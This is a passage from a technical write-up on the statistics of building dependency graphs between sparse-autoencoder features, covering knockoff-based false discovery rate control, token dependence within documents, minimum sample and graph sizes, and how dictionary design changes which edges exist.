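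For a Gaussian model of a sparse feature, Kⱼ is infinite if the feature is zero on even one token. The true distribution gives that value a positive probability, perhaps 0.95, but the Gaussian model gives it a probability of zero, so the ratio's denominator is zero. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the true and assumed distributions allow the same values. Barber and colleagues mention that the theory extends to other cases but do not present the extension. Adding a little noise to the zeros makes Kⱼ finite but hardly helps. In the 5% example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would still leave Kⱼ above 200,000 for 1,000 tokens.

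### When Gaussian knockoffs may still work

When Kⱼ is infinite, the theorem gives no useful bound on the FDR, but the FDR may still be low. The bound applies to every permitted importance measure, including ones that count zeros, and Barber and colleagues expect realistic measures to do much better. They show that Kⱼ can be replaced by a quantity that depends only on the information in the W values. For instance, if W depends on the data only through the sum of each predictor's products with the target, only the distributions of those sums have to match.

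Sums over thousands of activations are close to Gaussian, so the exact zeros may do little harm for frequent features with roughly linear relations. The approximation is poor for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 159 of 500,000 samples, an unrelated target is active on 0.8% of them, and both have the value 1 when active. They are active together about 1.2 times by chance. The probability of seven or more joint activations is about 3 in 10,000, while the probability that the corresponding sum for a Gaussian knockoff reaches seven is about 1 in 10 million. Large coincidences are therefore much more likely for the original feature than for its knockoff, and many will occur among millions of pairs. They produce large W values, and the procedure selects the features with the largest W values.

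Fan and colleagues measure closeness by the knockoffs' values instead of by the divergence. For each feature, the root-mean-square gap between the approximate knockoff column and the corresponding column of some set of valid knockoffs must shrink to zero as the sample grows. The analyst does not have to construct the valid knockoffs and may estimate the distribution from the same data used for selection, whereas the theorem of Barber and colleagues requires an estimate from separate data.

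Approximate FDR control can require much less than the divergence bound implies. Fan and colleagues used Gaussian knockoffs for predictors that followed a multivariate t distribution, whose tails are heavier than a Gaussian's but get lighter as the degrees of freedom, ν, increase. The bound would require ν well above 300 for their simulation, which had 300 observations and 400 predictors. With a linear target variable and the FDR level set at 0.2, the measured FDR was 0.238 for ν = 5 and between 0.190 and 0.206 for ν = 10, 20 and 50.

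But this simulation is reassuring only about heavy tails. In a multivariate t distribution, the average of each variable given the others is a linear function of them, so the simulation does not include the kind of nonlinear average that causes the false edge in the ReLU example. Barber and colleagues also point to examples from work on knockoffs generated by neural networks in which matching only the means and covariances of heavy-tailed predictors was not enough to control the FDR.

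Sparse features don't meet the closeness condition either. For the feature that equals 1 on 5% of tokens, even the best pairing of Gaussian values with valid knockoff values leaves a gap of about one standard deviation of the feature, however large the sample. The guarantee in ARK also holds only in the limit of large samples and requires the number of strong true predictors to grow without bound, so it is a poor fit for a feature with five neighbours.

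### Why model-X knockoffs are circular for a graph

Even an analyst who has the right distribution for the predictors faces another problem in a graph. For a single outside target, such as Enkhbayar's sentiment label, the analyst can learn how the features depend on each other from unlabelled text without learning which of them predict the label. In nodewise regression, however, every node is a predictor in all the regressions except its own. To run model-X knockoffs for every node, the analyst must therefore know the joint distribution of every set of p − 1 nodes. With three or more nodes, each pair appears together in at least one of these sets, so the analyst must already know every covariance.

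For Gaussian data, the covariances determine the precision matrix and therefore the graph, so there is nothing left to test. Likewise, in an Ising model, the rates at which features are active, alone and in pairs, determine all the couplings and therefore the graph.

In practice, the analyst has an estimate instead of exact knowledge, but the reasoning is still circular. To show that estimated Gaussian knockoffs can work, Barber and colleagues use the graphical lasso, which estimates a precision matrix and sets many of its entries to zero. They rely on conditions that guarantee the estimate has no false non-zero entries as the sample grows. If those conditions held for all the nodes together, the estimate would already be a graph without false edges, and the analyst would not need knockoffs to find one.

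When variables are not Gaussian, the distributions of the predictors do not always determine the graph. For example, three fair coins could all be independent, or the third could show heads exactly when the first two agree. Any two of the coins are independent in both cases, so the pairs have identical distributions, but the graph has no edges in the first case and all three in the second. Such exceptions depend on patterns that involve all the variables at once.

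Newer versions of model-X knockoffs still require a known or accurately estimated distribution. This includes the version in *Gold after Randomized Sand*, where Cao, Lin and colleagues (2025) extend the method to questions such as whether two predictors have equal effects. They also warn that the general recipe for non-Gaussian knockoffs, which draws one variable at a time given all the others, can be slow and can produce knockoffs that are too similar to the originals.

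### Conditional knockoffs

*Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (Huang and Janson, 2019) shows that the analyst can build exact knockoffs knowing only the family the data's distribution belongs to. The method holds fixed a summary that contains all the information in the data about the unknown parameters. Given this summary, the distribution of the data no longer depends on those parameters, so the analyst knows it and can build knockoffs from it.

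For Gaussian predictors, the summary is the sample means and covariance matrix. The construction resembles fixed-X knockoffs, except that it chooses the extra directions at random. It needs more than 2p observations, but it works for any kind of target and any permitted importance measure. In simulations with 1,000 predictors, it had almost the same power as knockoffs built from the true distribution, except when the number of observations was close to the minimum. If W also uses only inner products between columns, the FDR bound holds when either the predictors are jointly Gaussian or the target is linear in the predictors with Gaussian noise.

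This removes the circularity for Gaussian data, since it doesn't require knowing the covariances in advance. It doesn't help with sparse features, because the assumed family of distributions still has to be correct.

Huang and Janson also give a method for variables with a few possible values, which suits features that the analyst has reduced to on and off. It shuffles a variable's values only among observations in which all its neighbours have the same values. In the legal example, suppose section numbers (C) are the target, and legal text (A) and court names (B) are the predictors. B is active in 50 of the 100 legal passages and 90 of the other 900. The method shuffles B separately within the legal passages and within the others. On average, the knockoff is active together with C in 25 + 9 = 34 passages, the same as B, whereas an ordinary shuffle would give about 20.

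This shuffle leaves A's knockoff identical to A, so the procedure could never select A. Huang and Janson therefore split the data, shuffling some variables in one part and the rest in another. On a 32 × 32 grid of on/off variables from an Ising model, the method was nearly as powerful as knockoffs that used the true distribution.

This method is hard to use because the analyst must know which predictors are neighbours of each other. The list of edges can contain extras but must not miss any. It must also include the links that appear between the target's neighbours when the target is left out of the predictors, just as removing A linked B and C earlier. A generous list would be safe, but it quickly makes the method useless by creating too many groups to shuffle within. A feature with 10 on/off neighbours has up to 1,024 groups, and one with 20 can have over a million. Many would contain a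 single token, or only tokens on which the feature is off, so shuffling within them would change nothing. The method also discards how strongly each feature is active, which changes the meaning of an edge in the same way as in Bhalla and colleagues' Ising graph.

### Models with exact zeros

A zero-inflated model keeps both pieces of information. Let sⱼ be 1 if feature j is active and 0 if not, and let xⱼ be its value. For each pair, the logarithm of the probability contains four terms:

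a·sⱼsₖ + b·sⱼxₖ + c·xⱼsₖ + d·xⱼxₖ.

Each pair of features has four coefficients. One links whether the two features are active, one links their strengths, and the other two link whether one feature is active to the strength of the other. The pair has no edge exactly when all four coefficients are zero, by the same splitting argument as for the Gaussian density. Nodewise regression then has to predict both whether a feature is active and how strong it is. The model removes the mismatch at zero, but it can still misrepresent nonlinear relations among the active values, and it doesn't itself guarantee FDR control.

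*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses another type of model to generate artificial features for testing SAEs. It draws correlated Gaussian variables, one per feature, and switches a feature on when its variable exceeds a threshold, which is 1.64 for a feature that should be active 5% of the time. An active feature then gets a random strength from a Gaussian distribution with negative values set to zero. The standard version has 16,384 features with base rates between 0.05% and 40%.

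In principle, such a model could supply knockoffs with realistic zeros. The analyst would draw the hidden Gaussian variables given the observed features, make Gaussian knockoffs of the hidden variables, and apply the thresholds and random strengths to those knockoffs. If the model were correct, the results would satisfy the swap property exactly. However, the analyst must know the correlations between the hidden variables, which makes the method circular again for a graph within one layer. The graph of the hidden variables is also not the graph of the features, because knowing that a feature is on reveals only that its hidden variable is above the threshold.

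Thresholded Gaussian variables may also be too simple a model of activations. To include structure found in real concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a hierarchy that covers 10,880 of the features. In this hierarchy, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and features with the same parent are never active together. A knockoff model without this structure would produce impossible combinations, such as "golden retriever" without "dog".

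Neural networks can instead learn to generate knockoffs from data without assuming a fixed family of distributions. Huang and Janson describe the early results as promising but note that these methods have no theoretical guarantees. An analyst would therefore have to check the swap property on the features being studied.

### Graphs between two layers

The circularity disappears if the predictors and targets are different variables, such as the features of an early layer and those of a later one. We can know exactly how the early features depend on each other without knowing anything about which of them a later feature depends on. Model-X knockoffs also allow the target to depend on the predictors in any way, which suits a network whose layers compute nonlinear functions. Enkhbayar's study separates predictors from targets in this way, with the sentiment label as the only target.

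An edge in such a graph joins an early feature to a later one if they remain dependent given all the other early features. If A is an early feature and B and C are later ones, the graph can contain edges from A to B and from A to C, but not between B and C. It therefore represents different dependencies from the within-layer graph it replaces.

The analyst can use the same early-layer knockoffs for every target. As with nodewise regression, controlling the FDR of each target's list does not control it for the whole graph, but applying e-BH to the knockoff e-values of all pairs does. Any non-empty graph this procedure returns has at least 1/q edges per target on average, which means at least 2,000 edges for 200 targets at q = 0.1.

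The early features are still sparse and their distribution is still unknown, so Gaussian knockoffs fail for the same reasons as before. But the analyst can now concentrate on modelling one layer, using as much extra text as needed, without assuming the answer.

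## Is there enough independent data for graphs of this size?

More text improves a graph only if it adds independent observations. The theorems for whole graphs require independent rows of data, where each row holds the values of all the features on one token. Tokens from the same document are not independent. If one token in a contract activates a feature for legal text, many other tokens in that contract probably do too, so a second token from it adds less information than a token from a new document.

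### What a related token is worth

Suppose each document has m tokens, and the quantity we want to average has variance σ² and a correlation of r between any two tokens of the same document. Its sum over a document has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². This is larger than for independent tokens by the factor

1 + (m − 1)r,

which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of tokens by it gives the effective sample size. With 1,000 documents of 100 tokens and r = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 100,000 tokens are worth only about 9,200 independent rows. Longer documents would hardly help, because no document can be worth more than 1/r rows, or ten in this case.

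An analyst who treats all 100,000 tokens as independent gets standard errors that are 3.3 times too small. A test at the 5% level then reports an edge for about 55% of unrelated pairs.

The right value of r depends on the pair of features. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* gives a formula for the variance of the correlation between two unrelated series. The formula multiplies their autocovariances at each distance, so for two unrelated features, r is the product of their within-document correlations. If each has a correlation of 0.1, r is only 0.01 and the 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 50,000 independent rows. An r of 0.1 requires correlations of about 0.32. If either feature has no within-document correlation, r is zero and the effective sample size is not reduced. False edges should therefore concentrate among features that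 stay active through a document, such as those for its topic or style. In a conditional graph, r depends on the persistence that remains after adjusting for the other features.

Researchers who build networks from brain scans have the same problem. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, show that persistence biases the standard errors of correlations. A common correction, described in *Statistical approaches to temporal and spatial autocorrelation in resting-state functional connectivity*, applies one average persistence to every pair and is accurate only if persistence varies little across the brain. Afyouni and colleagues give a more general formula without this requirement, but they still assume that persistence does not change over time.

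### Why knockoffs fail on related tokens

Fixed-X knockoffs allow the predictors to persist from row to row, because the method treats their values as fixed numbers, but the noise in the target must be independent across rows. In nodewise regression, this noise is the part of one feature that the others can't predict linearly, and it may well persist through a document.

Suppose that a null predictor and the noise both have a within-document correlation of 0.32, and that the predictor is unrelated to the other features. Its knockoff can then be a column of new values at right angles to the original columns. If the analyst chooses the new column's direction at random, its values don't tend to stay high or low throughout a document. The sum of the original predictor's products with the noise then has 10.9 times the variance of the same sum for the knockoff. The original therefore has the larger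 absolute sum about 81% of the time, rather than the required 50%. If all nulls behaved this way, there would be at least 4.3 false selections for each one that the knockoff+ rule counts, and a list with an estimated FDP of 0.1 would have a true FDP of 0.43 or more.

Model-X knockoffs have a similar weakness if the analyst draws them one row at a time. The Gaussian formula adds fresh noise at every token, so a knockoff's values are less correlated from one token to the next than the original's. The swap property has to hold for whole columns, and this difference makes it possible to tell which column is the original. *High-Dimensional Knockoffs Inference for Time Series Data* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2021) extends the divergence bound for misspecified knockoffs to dependent rows. It finds no general reason for the divergence to vanish as the sample grows, so the FDR is not guaranteed to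 stay near its nominal level. Exact knockoffs would require the joint distribution of all feature values in a document, which is 51,200 values for 512 features and 100 tokens.

### How long features persist

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied ordinary SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. After a feature fired, they measured how strongly later activations still pointed in its direction, compared with the average token. The median persistence was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens, the longest distance they tested. It declined roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of about 0.32, so the value after 100 tokens was about 23% of the value after one. When they joined sentences from unrelated documents as a control, the exponent rose to about 0.9, and the value after 100 tokens fell to less than 2% of the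 value after one. So most of the long-range persistence comes from the document as a whole.

These figures can't be used directly as r, because an activation can point partly in a feature's direction while the feature's own value is zero. Persistence also varies a lot between features. When Luo and colleagues used each feature's previous value to improve the reconstruction of the next activation, between 76% and 91% of the features had positive weights, depending on the model and the SAE. The remaining features showed no sign of carrying over, so a single average correction would be too strict for some pairs and too lenient for others.

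Skipping a few tokens may not help much either. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that features for concepts often fire at scattered positions in a text instead of on adjacent tokens. Two distant tokens can then be as closely related as two neighbouring ones.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the correlation between activations a given distance apart also depends on where in the text they occur. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the next activation, though 500 directions would capture some of the variance of even an unrelated activation. Activations later in the text took more dimensions to describe, so early and late activations do not follow the same distribution.

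Some newer SAEs strengthen the dependence between tokens by design. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one part of the dictionary to have similar values on adjacent tokens. This may make the features easier to interpret, but an edge test on them will need more documents.

### Making the rows independent

The simplest remedy is to use one token per document. If the documents are independent draws from the same source and the analyst picks a random position in each, the rows are independent and have the same distribution, even though early and late tokens differ. The analyst must first remove near-copies of documents. The language model must still process each document up to the chosen token, so most of the computation yields no data.

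Another option is to average each document or passage into a single row. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* trains its dictionary on the average activation over a whole span of text. An edge between such features concerns what occurs in the same span rather than on the same token.

Analysts who want to use every token can resample whole documents, so that the spread of an estimated correlation across resamples reflects the dependence between tokens in a document. Working with whole documents would also improve the shuffled control in the Gemma study. Shuffling a feature's values token by token destroys their persistence from one token to the next, so the control has too few chance edges if the sample contains several tokens per document. Swapping a feature's whole sequence of values between documents of equal length would preserve that persistence. Neither procedure makes the knockoff proof apply to dependent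 tokens, and the improved control would still count indirect edges as genuine.

Chi and colleagues offer a version of knockoffs for time series. It splits the series into interleaved subsamples, such as the odd and even observations, so that a gap separates the rows within each. The analyst runs knockoffs on every subsample, converts the results to e-values, averages them and applies e-BH. Related rows then add at most

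C₀ρᵍn

to the FDR bound, where g is the number of skipped observations between rows, n is the length of the series, and the constants C₀ and ρ describe how strong the dependence is and how fast it fades, with ρ below 1.

In their simulations with 270 predictors and a nominal level of 0.2, the gap controlled the FDR but could greatly reduce power. For one linear model with 200 observations, lasso-based knockoffs without a gap had an FDR of 0.237 and a power of 0.992. Skipping one observation reduced these to 0.108 and 0.529, and skipping two reduced them to 0.013 and 0.016. With 500 observations, the power stayed at 0.999 even with the larger gap. Most of the simulated predictors had a correlation of only 0.2 from one observation to the next, so the small excess in FDR without a gap gives little reassurance about features that persist over hundreds of tokens.

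In an application to US inflation, the dividend yield of the S&P 500 had a selection frequency of 100% without a gap and 5% with a gap of one month. Chi and colleagues suspect that the original finding was spurious, although the loss of power could also explain part of the drop.

The method's theory assumes a stationary Markov chain, in which the next row depends on the past only through the current row. It also assumes that dependence fades exponentially and that the variables have densities. Sparse features violate the density assumption because they are often exactly zero, and the changing correlations that Lubana and colleagues found are evidence against stationarity. The Markov assumption can fail because a language model can use information from much earlier tokens that is missing from the current features. A power law with an exponent of 0.32 also fades far more slowly than any exponential.

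Even if the assumptions held, the gap g might have to be very large. With 100,000 tokens, C₀ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the extra term falls below 0.01 only when g reaches 153, which gives 154 subsamples of about 650 rows each. In their simulations, Chi and colleagues divided the nominal level by the number of subsamples, and they warn that the method may lack power if the target has too few true predictors for that lower level. At q = 0.1, a feature would need 1,540 neighbours. Taking one token from each of many documents is much simpler and avoids this requirement.

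### Minimum sizes for 512 and 131,072 features

The GGM knockoff filter needs twice as many independent rows as features, or 262,144 rows for a dictionary of 131,072 features. The version that chooses its settings from the data needs double that number. Large web collections contain enough documents to supply these rows using one token from each, but the regressions require a lot of computation. Each of the 131,072 regressions uses a table of original features and knockoffs with about 69 billion numbers. Knockoffs are rarely zero, so the sparsity of the original features does not make the table much smaller.

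The minimum number of rows also provides little information about most pairs. In the Gemma study, the average feature was active on about 0.1% of tokens, or roughly 270 of 262,144 rows. Two such features, if unrelated, would be active together in 0.27 rows on average. If they were never active together, nobody could tell whether they exclude each other or are just rare.

The minimum number of edges is a separate obstacle that more data does not remove. At q = 0.1 with the AND rule, the formula for the smallest graph gives about 668,000 edges for the full dictionary, so the filter could not have returned the 57,047-edge graph from the Gemma study. Even at a nominal level of 1, which would allow every edge to be false, the filter would need at least 66,847 edges. The study's 30 samples also had at most 6,000 rows combined.

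If every feature had five true neighbours, at least 51% of the edges in any non-empty graph the filter reported would be false. For its guarantee to hold, the filter would therefore have to return an empty graph in at least four out of five data sets.

| Method | Rows for 512 features | Smallest graph at 0.1 | Rows for 131,072 features | Smallest graph at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGM knockoff filter, AND rule | 1,024 | about 2,600 edges | 262,144 | about 668,000 edges |
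| Neighbourhood screening | no fixed minimum | 5,120 ordered pairs | no fixed minimum | about 1.3 million ordered pairs |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli on partial correlations | more than 512 | one edge | more than 131,072 | one edge |

The requirement for 512 features is realistic. One token from each of 1,024 documents would provide enough rows, and 2,600 edges are about 2% of all feature pairs. However, the graph would cover only those 512 features, and the rows would still not be Gaussian.

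Neighbourhood screening, the method of Koka and colleagues, always returns a graph, but it must select ten ordered pairs per node to reach an estimated FDR of 0.1. The total is 1,310,720 ordered pairs, or 655,360 edges if the method selects both directions of every edge. A graph with 57,047 edges would have an estimated FDR of 1.15, which gives no information about its quality.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure has no minimum graph size, but it divides q by about 23.5 for a dictionary this large. Reporting 57,047 edges at q = 0.1 requires that many p-values below 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to about 5.6 standard errors. With 262,144 independent Gaussian rows, a partial correlation of only about 0.015 would meet this threshold.

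Accurate p-values are hard to get this far from the centre of the distribution. Yu, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized e-value feature detection method with FDR control at multiple resolutions*, point out that valid p-values can be hard to construct when there are many variables. For rare features, the Gaussian approximation is worst at these extreme values. Dependence between tokens causes even larger errors. With a design effect of 10.9, a result that appears to be 5.6 standard errors from zero is actually only 1.7 standard errors away, and about one unrelated pair in eleven gets that far by chance. Resampling documents could correct the standard errors, but reading a p-value of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ directly from the resamples would take at least 35 million of them.

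### Screening candidate pairs

Screening reduces the problem by discarding unpromising candidates before the main test. Barber and Candès (2016), in *A knockoff filter for high-dimensional selective inference*, split the observations into two parts. They use the first to choose a list of candidate predictors for a single target, and the second to run knockoffs on that list. The second part must have at least twice as many rows as the list has entries. The analyst may choose the list by any method that uses only the first part.

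The original guarantee still holds if the list contains every true predictor. False candidates on the list don't invalidate it, because the second step tests them. Barber and Candès show that the FDR is at most q plus the probability that the screening misses a true predictor or the list is too long. If the screening misses a true predictor, the analyst can still make a valid claim about the smaller model, in which each predictor is tested given only the others on the list. If the screening missed legal text in the earlier example, the edge between court names and section numbers would be correct for the smaller model but false in the original graph.

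The guarantee no longer holds if screening and testing use the same rows. A null that passes the screening probably did so because it happened to correlate with the target in those rows, and that chance correlation also makes it look important in the main test.

The analyst can keep the screening observations in the final analysis by using exact copies as their knockoffs, as Li and Maathuis do when choosing their filter's settings. These observations help to rank the predictors without favouring an original over its knockoff. Candès and colleagues used this method in their search for genes related to Crohn's disease. They used 20% of the observations to choose a representative from each cluster of genetic variants, then included those observations in the final analysis.

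In a graph, every node needs its own list of candidate neighbours. With 100 candidates per node, each regression needs only 200 rows. But in a graph of 131,072 nodes, if each list had a 0.1% chance of missing a true neighbour, about 131 lists would be incomplete on average. The probability of at least one miss would be practically 1, so adding it to q would give a useless bound. The effect might be limited to edges near those nodes, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Regressions that use incomplete lists also condition on different sets of features, so the reported edges no longer belong to a single well-defined graph.

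The minimum number of edges in the GGM knockoff filter depends on the number of nodes, so shortening the candidate lists does not reduce it, but dropping nodes does. Li and Maathuis note that the error allowance can be divided unequally among nodes, so a node with no candidates needs no share. If screening on separate text left only 10,000 nodes with candidates, the minimum at q = 0.1 would fall to 51,000 edges. For the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, shorter lists directly loosen the p-value cutoff. With 100 candidates per node, at most 13.1 million pairs remain, and the cutoff for a graph of a given size becomes about 900 times looser.

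Omitting features may also leave weak links between those that remain, so few coefficients are exactly zero and nearly every reported edge is technically true. Barber and Candès therefore also count a selection as false if its estimated sign is wrong, and prove that knockoffs for a single target control this stricter error rate too. For feature graphs, the same control would mean that most reported edges have the correct sign, which distinguishes features that tend to be active together from features that tend to exclude each other.

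### Reusing the dictionary's training text

An SAE is also fitted to data, but this is not a problem if the edge tests use different documents. After training, the dictionary is a fixed rule for turning activations into feature values, so applying it to independent activations gives independent rows. A method that controls the FDR at q for every possible dictionary also controls it for the trained one. Barber and Candès use the same reasoning when they treat the first part of their data as fixed.

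This argument fails if we use the same text to train the dictionary and test the edges. Each row of feature values then depends on the other rows through the dictionary, and training may have fitted the features to coincidences in that text. For an extreme example, suppose an SAE with 1,000 features is trained on 1,000 tokens. It could give each token its own feature, with a value of 1 on that token and 0 on the others. The values of any 999 features would then determine the last one. The data would show perfect conditional dependence between features, but this pattern need not hold on other text.

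Real dictionaries are much less prone to this. Luo and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on about 500 million tokens, so a single document had little influence on most features. The effect is probably small, but the FDR theorems do not bound it, and rare features depend on fewer examples. Holding back some documents easily avoids the problem, but the analyst must also choose the dictionary size and sparsity without looking at the graph of the held-back text. Otherwise, the same text is used both to select the features and to test them.

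## Are edges well defined when features overlap?

Two features have an edge if knowing one helps predict the other even when all the other features are known. This definition works poorly when features overlap, because the other features may already contain the information the two share.

SAE dictionaries have far more features than the layer has dimensions. For example, the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-70m have 8,192 features for a 512-dimensional layer. If feature values were linear functions of the activation, at most 512 of them could vary freely, so the covariance matrix would have no inverse and the precision matrix would not exist. This usually doesn't happen because most features are zero on any given token. On a token with 64 active features, the active values are 64 functions of 512 numbers, so they need not determine one another. Overlap still causes problems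 for certain features, and in some SAEs for all of them.

### Duplicate features

Suppose a dictionary has two identical features for legal text, A₁ and A₂, and a feature for section numbers, C, that depends only on whether the text is legal. Once we know either A₁ or A₂, the other adds nothing about C. C is therefore conditionally independent of each of them given the rest, so the graph has no edge from C to either, and C looks isolated even though it depends on whether the text is legal.

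We could instead define C's neighbours as its Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about C. Here A₁ alone and A₂ alone each form such a set. Barber and colleagues give this ambiguity as the reason for defining nulls one variable at a time. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) explains that the intersection property guarantees a single boundary but rarely holds for embeddings, the vectors that represent words or texts in a model.

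According to *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017), the boundary is unique exactly when the variables common to all boundaries form a boundary by themselves. In a feature graph, those common variables are the features with an edge to C. An analyst can therefore check whether C's reported neighbours predict it as well as the whole dictionary does. If they do worse, either the test missed some neighbours or some features lack edges to C because they overlap with each other.

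The edges of near-duplicate features are uniquely defined in principle but hard to estimate. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, only about 2% of the variance of each remains after adjusting for the other. A regression then needs about 50 times as many observations to estimate their separate coefficients as precisely as if they were uncorrelated.

Knockoffs lose power for the same reason. Equicorrelated knockoffs of this pair have a correlation of at least 0.98 with their originals. Suppose one of the pair is a true neighbour with a correlation of 0.1 with the target, there are 1,024 independent rows, and importance is the absolute correlation with the target. W is then positive about 63% of the time, compared with 98% if the knockoff were unrelated to its original. Even if every candidate were a true neighbour of this kind, there would be about six negative W's for every ten positive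 ones, and the knockoff+ rule would rarely select anything at q = 0.1.

Other constructions can protect the rest of the dictionary from this pair, but not the pair itself, because no valid choice of D gives either feature an entry above 0.04. *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure* (2018) found that minimizing the average correlation between originals and knockoffs set many variables' entries in D far below 10⁻¹⁰, so the procedure could practically never select them. In one example, this method had no power, while a construction that maximizes the joint entropy of originals and knockoffs had almost full power.

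Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates among the active features of their SAEs. A stable feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary rarely fired together (their activations had a median correlation of at most 0.03), so similar directions don't imply similar activations. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that some SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.97). In the SAE it checked, each of those neighbours was inactive on more than 250 million tokens, so an analyst would drop them. Near-identical directions were more common in SAEs for an image model.

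Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared hundreds of SAEs and found more redundancy among the features that contribute most to the total activation. An analyst who chooses a few hundred features by average activation, as Enkhbayar did, is likely to keep these, so the few duplicates may be overrepresented in the selection.

### Why every edge is true in a TopK dictionary

The fixed count in a TopK SAE, which already caused trouble for the Ising graph, affects all pairs and not just duplicates. Take four features of which exactly two are active on every token (k = 2), and let s₁ to s₄ be 1 for active features and 0 for inactive ones. There are six possible patterns, one for each pair of active features. Assume that all six occur. To test for an edge between features 1 and 2, we hold features 3 and 4 fixed:

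| Features 3 and 4 | Features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Both active | Both inactive |
| Both inactive | Both active |
| One active | Exactly one active |

In the last row, feature 1 is the active one with some probability π, which lies strictly between 0 and 1 because both patterns occur. Feature 2 is active with probability 1 − π. If the two were conditionally independent, they would both be active with probability π(1 − π), which is positive. But they are never both active, so they are dependent given the rest. The same argument applies to the other five pairs, so the true graph is complete.

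The same holds for nearly every pair in a larger dictionary. Using the full activation values doesn't help, because when one place is left, a zero for feature 1 still means that feature 2 is positive.

If the true graph is complete, no reported edge can be false, so even a procedure that picks pairs at random has an FDR of zero. In that case, an FDR guarantee doesn't measure the quality of the reported graph.

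Reported graphs can still look sparse, because these dependences produce very small ordinary correlations when there are many features. If all patterns are equally likely, the correlation between two on/off values is −1/(p − 1), which is −0.33 for four features but −0.0001 for 8,192. With four features, s₁ = 2 − s₂ − s₃ − s₄, so an unpenalized regression predicts s₁ perfectly with a coefficient of −1 on every other feature. In a large dictionary, the lasso avoids this solution because the penalty on thousands of such coefficients would be huge.

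Statisticians face a related problem with compositional data, such as the shares of different microbes in a gut sample, where the variables add up to a constant. Bhaduri, Ma and Janson (2025), in *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses*, study a target outside the composition, such as whether a person has cancer. With an outside target, the effect is reversed. Each share can be computed from the others and so adds no information about the target, which makes every predictor null and leaves the tests with no power. The on/off values of a full TopK dictionary would cause the same problem in a study like Enkhbayar's, where the target is a sentiment label.

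Leaving out one predictor is a common fix, but it can make all the others non-null. This happens when disease depends only on the omitted microbe, because the others together determine its share. Bhaduri and colleagues instead look for the Markov boundary, which they prove is unique under mild conditions. Their method takes two predictors at a time and tests whether the pair carries information about the target once all the others are known. The pair can still add information because the others determine only the sum of the two.

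Other SAE designs do not fix the number of active features per token. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number can vary between tokens, and the other features on a token no longer determine whether the last one is active. But which features are active on one token then depends on the other tokens in the batch, which makes the rows dependent. Switching to a fixed threshold after training removes this source of dependence. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs compare each feature with its own threshold, so they have no shared limit.

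These designs allow missing edges but don't guarantee many. All the features come from the same activation, and their directions overlap, so weak dependences may remain between most pairs. Using only part of a TopK dictionary has a similar result, because the omitted features make up the difference in the count of active features. In both cases, the sign-based error rate of Barber and Candès is more useful than one that counts exact zeros.

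An analyst could also use a TopK SAE's values from before the selection step, which have no fixed count. But those values are linear functions of the activation, so in the SAEs of Lim and colleagues, a graph with more than 512 of them would have no precision matrix.

### Edges that depend on the dictionary

Even a well-defined edge may reflect how the SAE divided up the activations more than it reflects the language model. One cause is absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". We would expect the general feature to be active whenever the specific one is, but the SAE can build the "starts with L" direction into the "lion" feature and switch the general feature off for that word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this keeps the reconstruction perfect and reduces the sparsity penalty, because the SAE needs less activation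 for the same word.

Absorption turns a positive dependence into a negative one, even though the text and the language model are unchanged. It can also add edges. When a third feature depends on a word's first letter, the general feature accounts for that dependence before absorption. Afterward, the "lion" feature carries information about the first letter that the general feature lacks, so it gets its own edge to the third feature.

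Dictionary size matters too, because a broad feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on GPT-2. In the larger SAE, 657 features had no close match in the smaller one. The other 879 each resembled one of the smaller SAE's 768 features, so some of those 768 must have had more than one counterpart. SAEs can also mix correlated features together when too many or too few features are active, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found in artificial data with known features. A feature that contains part of another can acquire that feature's edges.

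Training with a different random seed changes the nodes again. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M. The first two shared 42% of their features, and about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Sharing decreased as the dictionary grew. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. The figures also depend on how researchers match features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that matching by direction, activation pattern, effect on the output or verbal explanation can pair different features.

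Some evidence also suggests that much of a dictionary reflects the model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of up to 131,072 features on two models that represent each text as a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had matches at all five larger sizes. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew but came back at still larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Peng and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries recover more of a fixed set of features, starting with the most common.

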